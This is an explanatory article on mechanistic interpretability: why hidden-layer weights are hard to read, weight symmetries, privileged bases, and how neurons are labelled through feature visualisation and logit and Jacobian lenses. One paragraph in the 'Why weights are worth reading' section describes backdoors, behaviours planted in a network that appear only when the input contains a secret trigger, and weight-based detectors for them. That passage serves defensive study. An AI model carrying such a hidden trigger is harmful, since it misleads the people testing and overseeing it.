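# Why hidden-layer weights in neural networks are hard to interpret

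## What hidden-layer weights are, and the three barriers to reading them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. It turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Numbers called weights set how strongly the output of one unit affects the input of another. A training procedure, rather than a person, chooses these numbers. It starts from random values and adjusts them, example by example, until the outputs are good enough. Together with the architecture (the fixed plan of which units feed which), the finished weights determine what the network computes on any input.

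Anyone with a neural network's file can look at every weight in it, but the weights are hard to interpret, especially in the middle of the network, where each one connects two units that have no obvious meaning to a person. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, has had to find ways around this problem.

### Neurons, layers and weight matrices

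A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by its own weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. One common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. In symbols, neuron $j$ with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ has the output

$$h_j = f\Big(\sum_i W_{ji}\,x_i + b_j\Big).$$

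An input with a positive weight excites the neuron, and an input with a negative weight inhibits it. A layer is a group of neurons that share the same inputs. Its weights form the weight matrix $W$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input. Without the non-linear function, stacking layers would be pointless, because multiplying by one matrix and then by another is the same as multiplying once by their product.

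A hidden layer is one whose inputs and outputs are both internal to the network, so that neither end of its weights is a pixel, a word or an answer. (Many texts also count the layer next to the pixels as the first hidden layer.)

Most of the early work on reading weights used convolutional networks, which process images. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so a detector for vertical edges works anywhere in the image. Each detector is a channel. The weights between two such layers form a four-dimensional array, indexed by relative x position, relative y position, input channel and output channel. The two positions specify a place in a small window, the input channel is the earlier detector that supplies a value, and the output channel is the later detector that receives it.

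Language models use a different architecture, the transformer. *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024), a set of course notes, lays it out in a common notation. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in an embedding matrix. That vector starts the residual stream, a running sum kept at each token position. Every later layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this way of describing the architecture.

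Two kinds of block alternate along the stream. An attention block moves information between positions. For the token at position $i$, each of the block's attention heads computes a score $a_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to $i$, and adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

to the stream at $i$, where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, written as a row. The scores change with the text; the matrix $W_{OV}$ does not. An MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, also called a feedforward block) works on each position separately and computes $g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$, with $g$ a non-linear function. The layer in the middle is often four times as wide as the stream, and its units are the neurons of a transformer. After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each candidate next token, which a final step turns into probabilities.

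### What stays fixed from one input to the next

Researchers draw pictures of several quantities inside a network, and it is easy to confuse them. Suppose that two hidden neurons, $a$ and $b$, feed a third neuron, $c$, through weights of 2 and −3. Neuron $c$ has no bias and applies a ReLU, and it feeds the network's final score through a weight of 4. Three different inputs might then give these values:

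| Input | Activation of $a$ | Activation of $b$ | Activation of $c$ | Score | Gradient of score with respect to $a$ | Attribution to $a$ | Weight from $a$ to $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Third | 3 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 24 | 2 |

An activation $a$ is the value a neuron takes on one particular input. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as $a$ rises slightly. An attribution estimates how much a neuron contributed to the output. The table calculates it by multiplying activation by gradient, the simple version used in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues chose this version for convenience and thought no method then available was clearly right.

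Only the last column is the same in every row, but the weight's effect changes. On the second input, neuron $b$ pushes $c$ below zero, so the ReLU outputs zero and the weight of 2 doesn't affect the score. A weight is therefore best thought of as a conditional rule: if $a$ is active, $c$ receives twice $a$'s activation, whatever else $c$ receives.

Whether a researcher studies activations or weights depends on the question. Rohin Shah's summary of this line of work in the Alignment Newsletter treats activations as the main object for explaining a model's behaviour on a given input, and weights as the main object for studying circuits. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses "circuit" to mean a group of meaningful units and the weights connecting them that together carry out a recognisable algorithm.

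### Why weights are worth reading

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and the number of possible images grows exponentially with the length of the list, so testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) treats this as the problem that any approach to interpretability has to overcome. Realistic images fill a much smaller region, but Olah argues that this region still has a great many dimensions, because an arbitrary object could enter any given photograph from any side.

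Researchers can avoid the problem by studying toy networks with few inputs, or by explaining what happens near a single example. Saliency maps take the second approach, highlighting the pixels that most affected one classification. The attribution graphs of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) also take this approach, tracing the steps behind a language model's response to a particular prompt.

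Programmers deal with the same difficulty by reading code. A person can understand a program that accepts more inputs than anyone could ever run, because the code describes its behaviour on all of them. Olah argues that the weights are likewise a finite description of the network, "if we can somehow understand them". *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) also treats weights as the natural parts for a global description, because they give the direct effect of one unit on another in every context where the two appear.

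The advantage is easiest to see with a backdoor, a behaviour that someone plants in a network to appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. A tester who never tries the trigger sees nothing wrong, but whatever produces the behaviour is always in the weights. Earlier detectors search weights for signs of backdoors, which *Weight Oracles* (2026) cites as encouraging, but they need either a labelled collection of backdoored models to learn from or a fixed set of features.

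The comparison with programs goes back to *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), which likens studying a network to reverse engineering a large compiled binary. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions and drops the names and comments, so someone who has only the binary sees every instruction without the text that helped explain it. In the analogy, the weights are the compiled instructions. Olah later extended the analogy by comparing the architecture to the processor that runs the binary, the activations to the program's memory, and a neuron (or another direction in activation space) to a variable.

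A weight is meaningless to a reader who does not know what its two ends represent, just as the instruction `y = x + 5` is meaningless to one who does not know what `x` and `y` hold. Size alone need not prevent interpretation, since people manage to reverse engineer operating systems, which are also enormous. But the work is unlikely to be quick, and Olah considers it no easier than reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

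The analogy has a weakness, however. A binary normally comes from source code in which a person defined variables, so the reverse engineer knows there are variables to recover. With a network, we have to assume that separate, meaningful variables exist. Olah makes this assumption openly and concedes that many individual neurons do not behave like variables.

### The exception at the first layer

The first-layer weights of a vision network are easy to look at because each one multiplies the red, green or blue value of a pixel. A first-layer neuron that covers a window of 7 by 7 pixels has three weights at each position, one per colour, so its weights can be displayed as a small colour picture with zero as mid-grey. The picture shows the pattern that excites the neuron most, such as a stripe at some angle or a patch of one colour beside another. Voss and colleagues note that researchers routinely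 print such pictures.

The method fails at the next layer, where each position in the window has one weight for every channel of the previous layer. There may be dozens or hundreds of these weights instead of three. A screen has only three primary colours, so it can't give each channel its own, and a person can't picture "channel 37". Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues observed in 2018 that much interpretability research dealt with a network's input and output, where the numbers stand for colours and class labels, although the network's power comes from the layers in between.

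Language models have a counterpart to the readable first layer. The simplest transformer, the zero-layer model that Loftus and colleagues include in their notes, has no blocks and only multiplies the embedding matrix by the unembedding matrix. Each entry of the product connects a current token to a possible next token. Both are pieces of text, so a reader can check whether the number is sensible. If an MLP block is added between the two matrices, the weights in its $W_{\text{in}}$ can't be checked this way, because each one connects a coordinate of the residual stream to an unnamed neuron.

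### How rarely anyone looked

Voss and colleagues found the neglect of hidden weights odd, and used a comparison with neuroscience to explain why. Mapping which neurons in a brain connect to which is a major scientific undertaking, and even a complete map would not show whether each connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. People who study artificial networks already have all of this information. Yet in 2021 they could list only a few ways that researchers had looked at weights: pictures of first-layer weights, some mostly older work that reasoned by hand about toy networks, and aggregate statistics. As far as they knew, nobody before their own circuits project had matched weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms.

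Aggregate statistics of a network's weights can predict its overall performance without showing what any one weight is for. *Weight Oracles* cites a 2020 result in which such statistics predicted the performance of trained networks with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98, without running the networks on any data.

The circuits project had a better example of actually reading weights. Its members studied ten neurons in an image classifier that respond to curves, and one member then set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, without looking at the originals. The replacement had around 50,000 parameters and detected curves, though it handled colours and textures less well than the original. Shah, in the newsletter, took this as strong evidence that the researcher understood the mechanism, but noted that 50,000 parameters is far fewer than the billions in a large language model.

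The 2021 remark is now somewhat out of date. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for the inputs on which removing a single weight changes the model's predictions. They had a language model write a short description of those inputs, then checked the description on text it had not seen. A single short description held up for 12 to 31% of the weights in sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero, and for a smaller share in ordinary dense transformers.

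According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), the field's main methods need activations from running the network, access to its internal states, or both. The paper's experiments instead give a language model only the weights, written out as text, which the paper describes as closer to reading a program than to watching a computation.

### The three barriers

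Voss and colleagues name three things that may have put researchers off studying hidden-layer weights: contextualisation, indirect interactions, and dimensionality and scale. This is their judgement after working with such weights for a long time, and they did not test whether it explains other researchers' habits. They also say that interpretability methods often fail to catch on because they are hard to use.

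Interpreting a weight requires contextualisation, which means identifying what the units at its two ends represent. A grid of weights from channel 37 to channel 112 with positive values in its upper rows is uninformative if we don't know what the channels detect. If the first detects car windows and the second detects cars, the grid means that windows in the upper part of the view count as evidence for a car. We can't get this meaning from the weights alone, partly because one can reorder or rescale the hidden units of many networks without changing any output.

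Indirect interactions are effects of one unit on another that no single stored weight represents. If one neuron feeds a second through a weight of 2, and the second feeds a third through a weight of −3, the first inhibits the third with a strength of 6 whenever the second neuron's ReLU is active, but −6 isn't stored anywhere in the file. Such interactions are common in transformers. For example, a neuron in the second MLP block adds its output to the residual stream, which a neuron in the ninth block takes as input, but no weight matrix has an entry for the pair. Researchers have to compute these connections by multiplying stored weights, and they call the results expanded weights or virtual weights.

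The barrier of dimensionality and scale is that there are too many weights to look at. A single convolutional layer with a 3 by 3 window, 256 input channels and 256 output channels has 589,824 of them. Voss and colleagues generally began with the largest weights. This left many small weights that nobody had time to examine, and they did not know how much of the network's computation those weights accounted for.

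Progress on one barrier can make another worse. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* takes a one-layer transformer and writes out its indirect connections explicitly, so that each has units at both ends that a person could hope to name. This increases the number of parameters from 2.9 million to about 331 million.

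## Why a weight has no meaning apart from what it connects

The contextualisation barrier arises because a weight is the strength of a connection between two units, and in a hidden layer neither unit comes with a label. Someone who has just the number therefore knows only that something affects something else by a certain amount. According to *Visualizing Weights*, it is easy to observe every activation, weight and gradient, but hard to work out what the values represent.

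One might still hope that the number itself carries some of the meaning. Perhaps a weight of 20 matters more than a weight of 2, or neighbouring entries in a matrix belong together. Neither is safe to assume, because many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the changes that turn one such set into another. In the strictest sense, a symmetry is a change $g$ to the weights $\theta$ that leaves the network's output alone on every input:

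$$f(g\cdot\theta,\,x) = f(\theta,\,x)\quad\text{for all } \theta \text{ and } x.$$

### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Take an MLP block, $g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$, where $g$ is now the non-linear function again. Each column of $W_{\text{in}}$ holds the incoming weights of one neuron, and the matching row of $W_{\text{out}}$ holds its outgoing weights. Swapping two columns and the two matching rows puts the same neurons in a different order. If $P$ is the matrix that does the reordering, then

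$$g(xW_{\text{in}}P)\,P^{-1}W_{\text{out}} = g(xW_{\text{in}})\,PP^{-1}W_{\text{out}} = g(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}.$$

The first step works because $g$ treats every neuron separately and in the same way. A layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ possible orders, and *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the count for a whole network as at least the product of these factorials over its hidden layers. For two hidden layers of ten neurons each, that makes about 13 trillion different files for one function. "Channel 37" therefore identifies only a neuron's position in the file. Comparing the weights of two separately trained networks entry by entry is pointless until someone has matched up their neurons.

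Rescaling a neuron's weights can change their size without changing the network's output. In the small network of the previous section, neurons $a$ and $b$ feed neuron $c$ through weights of 2 and −3, and $c$ feeds the score through a weight of 4. We can multiply the incoming weights of $c$ by 10, to get 20 and −30, and divide its outgoing weight by 10, to get 0.4. When $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 1, the activation of $c$ rises from 3 to 30, but the score is still 12. When $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the ReLU outputs zero in both versions. This works for any positive factor $k$, because $\text{ReLU}(kz) = k\,\text{ReLU}(z)$. If the neuron has a bias, it must also be multiplied by $k$.

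So the weight from $a$ to $c$ can be 2 or 20 without changing what the network does, even though a list of the network's largest weights would differ. But the weights into $c$ keep their signs and their ratio of 2 to −3, and the product along the path from $a$ to the score is 8 in both versions (2 × 4, or 20 × 0.4).

The symmetry depends on the non-linear function. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, for which the rescaling is not exact. Networks that use the S-shaped function tanh have a different symmetry, because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$. Reversing the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights turns excitatory weights into inhibitory ones, and vice versa, but the network still computes the same function.

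The function a network computes limits what its weights can be but doesn't fix each one's value, so the weights are only partly arbitrary. For tanh networks that meet certain conditions, Zhao and colleagues report that the function determines the weights up to reordering and sign flips. ReLU networks can have other symmetries. For example, a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(0x + 0)$ and one that computes $\text{ReLU}(0x - 1)$ both output zero for every $x$, yet no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. In two-layer ReLU networks, reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries unless two neurons switch on and off along the same boundary. Additional, hidden symmetries are more likely in deeper networks and less likely in wider ones.

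### Rotating the residual stream

Transformers allow a much larger change. Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions. An early neuron writes to it by adding a multiple of its output vector, (1, 0), and a later neuron reads from it by taking the dot product with its input vector, (0.6, 0.8). The strength of the connection between them is

$$1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.6.$$

Now rotate the whole stream by 90 degrees, so that every vector $(p, q)$ becomes $(-q, p)$. The output vector is now (0, 1) and the input vector is (−0.8, 0.6). All four stored numbers have changed, but the connection is

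$$0 \times (-0.8) + 1 \times 0.6 = 0.6.$$

The same holds in any number of dimensions, because a rotation preserves dot products. *ARO* (2026) states the rule for a full transformer: rotate every matrix that produces input for the stream, and apply the opposite rotation to every matrix that consumes it. For an MLP block and a rotation matrix $Q$, with the stream written as a row as before, this gives

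$$g\big((xQ)(Q^{\top}W_{\text{in}})\big)\,W_{\text{out}}Q = g(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}Q.$$

The rotation cancels before it reaches the non-linear function, so the neurons' activations don't change, and the block's output is rotated in the same way as the rest of the stream. A rotation of a 1,280-dimensional stream has 818,560 angles that can be chosen independently.

*QuaRot* (2024) uses this freedom to rotate language models so that they can be stored and run with 4-bit numbers, which is easier when no coordinate has extreme values. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested the symmetry directly by multiplying a trained model's matrices by a random rotation. The model had about 200 million parameters, and they had altered its normalisation layers to make the symmetry exact. The loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 3.02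 before the rotation and barely changed after it, by less than it did when the same model was trained from a different random start.

A related cancellation happens inside each attention head. The matrix $W_{OV}$ is the product of two stored matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Multiplying $W_V$ on the right by any invertible matrix and $W_O$ on the left by its inverse leaves $W_{OV}$ unchanged. The two matrices that produce the attention scores allow the same kind of change.

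| Change to the weights | Where it works exactly | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the neurons | Any layer whose neurons share one non-linear function | The position of each weight | The set of weights belonging to each neuron |
| Multiply incoming weights by a positive number and divide outgoing ones by it | ReLU neurons | The size of each weight | Signs, ratios among a neuron's incoming weights, products along paths |
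| Reverse the signs of incoming and outgoing weights | tanh neurons | Whether a weight is positive or negative | Products along paths through the neuron |
| Rotate the stream | Transformers with suitable normalisation | Nearly every entry of every matrix that touches the stream | Dot products between output and input vectors |
| Insert an invertible matrix and its inverse | Inside an attention head | The entries of $W_V$ and $W_O$ | $W_{OV}$ |

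If two weight files compute the same function, a number that differs between them can't describe the function on its own. In the rotation example, rotating the stream changes the later neuron's entry of 0.8 but not the product of 0.6, which describes the connection between the two neurons. This is one reason to study virtual weights instead of the stored entries. But even if no symmetry changes the product, it only shows that the first neuron excites the second with a strength of 0.6. To interpret that connection, we also need to know what each neuron detects.

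### Privileged bases

We can rotate the residual stream without changing the network's function if we adjust the surrounding weights to match, but rotating the inputs to a layer of ReLU neurons can change the function even if we rotate the outputs back. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1). The ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 90 degrees, they become (1, 1), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ because the ReLU acts on each neuron's input separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes.

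Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. A basis is the set of axes along which we write a vector's coordinates. It is privileged when something in the architecture makes features, the meaningful units of representation, more likely to line up with the axes. The usual cause is a non-linear function applied to each coordinate. Olah compares this to a processor whose instructions act on whole bytes. Programs end up storing one thing per byte because scattering its bits across several bytes would be awkward.

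In a transformer, the tokens, attention patterns and MLP neuron activations have privileged bases. The residual stream does not, because every block reads from it and writes to it through matrices that would work equally well with other axes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reserve the word "neuron" for an axis of a privileged basis, and say that asking whether a neuron is interpretable makes sense only in such a basis. They add that a privileged basis does not guarantee interpretable neurons, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

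In a simple convolutional image classifier, a weight between two hidden layers connects two channels. Each channel lies on a privileged axis, so we can ask what it detects. In a transformer's MLP block, a stored weight connects a neuron to a coordinate of the residual stream. We can reasonably ask what the neuron detects, but the architecture gives the coordinate's axis no special role.

### Why the stream's axes are not quite arbitrary

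The first of two complications is normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block reads it. RMSNorm divides the vector by its overall size, which a rotation doesn't affect. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of all the coordinates, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. But one can rewrite a LayerNorm model as an equivalent RMSNorm model by moving the subtraction, along with the learned scales and offsets, into the neighbouring matrices, after which the rotation is exact.

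The other complication is that the axes of the stream do not appear arbitrary in practice. If they were, large values should spread out over many coordinates. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers certain coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in their smaller model, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached absolute values above 6.

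They then looked for the cause. Removing the axis-dependent parts of LayerNorm did not get rid of the outliers. Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic were another possible cause, but the rotated model worked as well as the original, which is evidence against them. The team also trained models with fixed random rotations inserted wherever a block read from or wrote to the stream. These models learned as well as the ordinary one, and the outliers vanished from the stream. When all blocks shared a single rotation, the outliers reappeared in the axes in which the blocks computed. The remaining candidate was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each stored number separately and so treats the stored axes differently from any others. The team identified Adam as the cause only provisionally.

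In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, a simpler algorithm that has no preferred axes. They measured excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and grows as extreme values become more common. It rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is one small model, but the contrast is hard to explain except by the choice of optimizer. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space.

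So in practice the stream does have some special axes, and a researcher may want to know what the outlier coordinates are for. But they come from how the weights were trained. The function doesn't depend on them, since it stays the same when a rotation spreads them out.

### Could the wiring reveal the meaning?

A good objection is that the network's inputs and outputs have labels, even though its hidden units don't, so we could start from the pixels or tokens and work inwards, interpreting one layer at a time. The symmetries don't rule this out. If we reorder the neurons, their connections to the labelled inputs move with them, so a label worked out from those connections would be the same in every equivalent version of the network.

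In very shallow networks, weights can be understood through the model's inputs and outputs. Olah points out that linearity makes it possible to describe every operation in a transformer with no MLP blocks this way, much as some functions in a program can be described by their arguments and return value alone. A one-layer transformer with an MLP block is almost as easy to describe. Elhage and colleagues show that multiplying the token embeddings by the neurons' input weights gives a number for each pair of token and neuron, which measures how much the token directly excites or inhibits the neuron. A similar product covers tokens that reach the neuron through an attention head. Multiplying the neurons' output weights by the unembedding matrix gives each neuron's effect on every possible next token. These formulas leave out biases and normalisation, but they link each neuron to a list of input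 tokens and a list of output tokens without running the model on any text.

The difficulty starts when one MLP block feeds another. A neuron in the second block depends on neurons in the first, whose labels are already approximate, and its meaning isn't just the sum of their labels. Suppose a neuron receives a weight of 1 from a window detector and a weight of 1 from a wheel detector, each of which is either 0 or 1. With a bias of −1.5, the neuron responds only to windows and wheels together, but with a bias of −0.5, it responds to either. Its meaning changes even though the weights and their labels stay the same. We can work this out in our heads for two inputs, but not for hundreds of inputs that take many values, and a dozen further layers. Elhage and colleagues accept that the approach gets harder as a network gets deeper. The two main obstacles they name are that the neurons are difficult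 to understand and that there are enormous numbers of them.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares transformers that have the same architecture but different random starts, and proposes that they compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. Directions fixed by shared input and output weights stay the same from one model to the next, while directions internal to the middle layers rotate, so the labelled inputs and outputs seem to fix only some of the directions in the stream. The weights themselves did not match even after a search over reorderings, rescalings and rotations, which the paper attributes to each block having several parameter settings that do the same job.

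Neuroscientists face the objection in a harder form, since a connectome, the wiring diagram of a brain, lacks the signs and strengths of the connections. *Connectomes*, a recent review, reports a widespread view that the wiring is necessary for understanding function but not sufficient. Still, wiring can reveal a surprising amount about function. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the connections in the fruit fly's optic lobe to predict that six cell types belong to a circuit for seeing shapes and encode the local orientation of what the fly sees, which later experiments would have to test. The optic lobe is a favourable place to try this because it lies just behind the eye, where researchers know what the inputs represent.

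In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the fly's motion-detecting pathways with 45,669 neurons of 64 types, connected as in the real fly, and trained the model's 734 unknown parameters until it could detect motion in video. Its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, and it correctly predicted whether a cell prefers light or dark for all 32 types where the answer was known. With random parameters, the same wiring was poor at predicting which direction of motion cells prefer. Even after training, one cell type preferred upward motion in some of 50 models, downward motion in others, and no direction in the rest. In tests on simulated networks that recognised digits, models given only which connections existed predicted activity that had a median correlation with the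 true activity of 0.85 when 10% of possible connections were present, but 0.38 when 80% were. Adding estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, likewise showed in theory that a connectome often fails to determine the activity, but that recordings from a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity.

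People who study artificial networks can already calculate every activation exactly, which is the kind of prediction these projects hope to achieve. But they still lack a description of what each unit responds to. Lappalainen and colleagues needed such descriptions too, and reading their finished model's parameters did not provide them. They therefore showed the model flashes of light and moving edges, and recorded which cells responded.

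## How the two ends of a weight are given a meaning

Showing a unit many inputs and recording its responses works in both flies and artificial networks. In an artificial network, researchers can also compute how to change an input to make the unit respond more strongly, and repeat this until the response is very strong.

### Pictures as variable names

In image models this procedure is called feature visualisation. It starts from an image of random noise. The researcher runs the network on it and computes the gradient of one neuron's activation $h_j$ with respect to every pixel, which shows whether each pixel should become slightly brighter or darker to excite the neuron more. All the pixels then change by a small step $\eta$ in that direction,

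$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial h_j(x)}{\partial x},$$

and the process repeats, often hundreds of times. Without further constraints it tends to end in fine-grained noise that excites the neuron and looks like nothing, so practitioners favour smooth images, or images that still excite the neuron after a small shift or rotation. The final picture might show car windows, or fur, or a curve at some angle. No photographs are needed.

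*Visualizing Weights* describes these pictures as automatic variable names. They label neurons in the way that invented names label the unnamed values in a compiled program. Part of their appeal is that one image, produced without human effort, often reveals a lot about the neuron. If it doesn't, a researcher can study the neuron in more depth and use the resulting description as the label.

To read the weights into a neuron, the researcher picks the input channels with the largest weights to it. The weights between two channels form a small two-dimensional grid, with one number for each position in the filter. The researcher draws this grid as a heat map, with feature visualisations of the input channel and the output neuron at either end. For example, if the visualisations show windows for channel 37 and a car for channel 112, the researcher can read the grid between them as a map of where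 windows count as evidence for a car.

One grid is rarely enough, because a neuron has many inputs. A small multiple is a row or table of such grids, drawn the same way so that readers can compare them. *Visualizing Weights* uses one to show several inputs to a single neuron, and a larger table to show all the connections among a family of curve detectors. If the detectors respond to curves at different angles, for instance, a reader can use the table to check whether the pattern of weights rotates with the curves, which a single grid can't show.

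This method is somewhat circular, because the picture of the receiving neuron comes from optimising through all the layers below it, including the weights it is supposed to help explain. Agreement between the picture and the weights is therefore limited evidence. They can still disagree, however. If a grid of weights showed windows exciting the car neuron only from below the wheels, that would be a reason to doubt one of the labels.

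### The car neuron, position by position

Small multiples divide a neuron's incoming weights up by channel. One can also divide them by position, which gives a list of weights for each place in the window, one for every input channel. Feature visualisation can be applied to this list too, because it works for any weighted combination of neurons. For position $p$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_i W_{p,i}\,h_i(x),$$

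where $h_i$ is the activation of input channel $i$ and $W_{p,i}$ is its weight at that position. The resulting picture shows what the weights at $p$ are collectively looking for.

Suppose a neuron has these made-up weights. In the upper part of its input window, the weight is 0.8 from a car-window detector and −0.5 from a wheel detector. In the lower part, the weights are −0.4 and 0.9. Optimising an image for the upper part gives a picture of car windows, since wheels would lower the total, and optimising for the lower part gives a picture of wheels. *Visualizing Weights* shows this kind of result for a real car neuron in InceptionV1, the image classifier that the circuits project studied. Arranged by position, the pictures show car windows above wheels, like a crude drawing of a car.

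This is a compact way to view a neuron's weights. A 5 by 5 window needs only 25 pictures, even with hundreds of input channels, while small multiples need a grid for each channel inspected. But each picture merges many weights, so it doesn't show which channels contributed or how strongly. An inhibitory weight appears only as the absence of something.

The method fails when one position responds to several very different things. If the neuron had weights of 0.9 from both a wheel detector and a cat's-paw detector in the lower part of the window, either a wheel or a paw there would excite it. A single optimised image might show only wheels, or a confusing mixture of wheels and paws. Small multiples would work better because they show the wheels and the paws in separate grids. *Visualizing Weights* predicts this kind of problem for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated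 things, and for neurons that respond to one thing in several very different forms.

A neuron that nobody manages to label may still be meaningful. The researchers who first studied InceptionV1 found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who was one of them, blames the network's architecture for much of the difficulty. But he also thinks the weak tools of the time made the late layers seem less coherent than they were.

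### Labels from text

Feature visualisation is awkward in language models because text is made of separate tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts. Researchers usually run the model on a large collection of text instead, record each neuron's activation at every token, and keep the passages that produced each neuron's highest activations. A person can then look for what those passages have in common.

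Because there are hundreds of thousands of neurons, researchers have a second language model write a short description of each one. They then need to test the descriptions. In one test, called simulation, a model uses only the description to predict where the neuron will fire in new text, and its predictions are scored against the real activations. In another, a model writes new text that should make the neuron fire if the description is right. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* and concluded that neurons in language models can be described concisely and that their firing can be predicted.

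Earlier results were less encouraging. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists the complaints that had turned researchers away from neurons, including that automated descriptions often fit poorly and that they change with the collection of text. For example, if a neuron responds to the word "charge", its top passages will be about crime in a collection of court judgments and about electricity in a collection of physics papers. Top passages also show only the extreme cases. Most of the time, a neuron may activate moderately, on text that looks quite different.

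Even a perfect description of this sort covers only the inputs that make a neuron fire. It leaves out the neuron's effect on the rest of the network.

### Labels from what a neuron adds

When a neuron in an MLP block fires, it adds its output vector (its row of $W_{\text{out}}$), multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Researchers also add vectors to the stream, called steering vectors, to push a model's behaviour in some direction. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

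The output vector can be labelled as in the one-layer model of the previous section, by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix to get a number for every token. The neuron promotes the tokens with the highest numbers, and the top ten or twenty serve as the vector's label. If they are "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Friday", the neuron apparently makes the names of weekdays more likely. In a deep model, however, this label does not reflect anything that later layers do with the vector.

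Geva and colleagues applied this projection to the output vectors of MLP neurons in the early 2020s, and Dar and colleagues extended it to a model's weight matrices more generally. The logit lens, a closely related technique from 2020, applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream at a middle layer to see which next token the model would predict if it stopped there. Many variants have followed. In *the logit lens zoo*, mischief (2026) loosely defines a lens as anything that turns a model's activations into something people can more or less interpret, usually a distribution over tokens.

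Direct projection works to some extent because each layer adds to the stream without erasing it, so a vector added in the middle is still part of the sum at the end. It works best in the last few layers, where little remains to be added, and becomes unreliable in earlier layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call the logit lens useful but often brittle.

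### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a better way to label vectors in the middle of a model. It measures what the later layers typically do to a vector and includes this in the label.

Take the residual stream $x_t$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and nudge it very slightly. The nudge passes through all the remaining layers and changes the final-layer stream, written $y_{t'}$ for position $t'$, both at the same position and at later ones. For a small enough nudge, the change at the end is a fixed matrix times the nudge. This matrix of derivatives is the Jacobian, and backpropagation, the same calculation that training uses, computes it. The matrix depends on the text, so the method averages it:

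$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial y_{t'}}{\partial x_t}.$$

The average runs over a thousand prompts, all positions $t$ in each prompt, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. To label a column vector $v$ at layer $\ell$, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, and sorts the tokens by their scores in $W_U J_\ell v$. To read the full stream, one also applies the model's usual normalisation between the two multiplications. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

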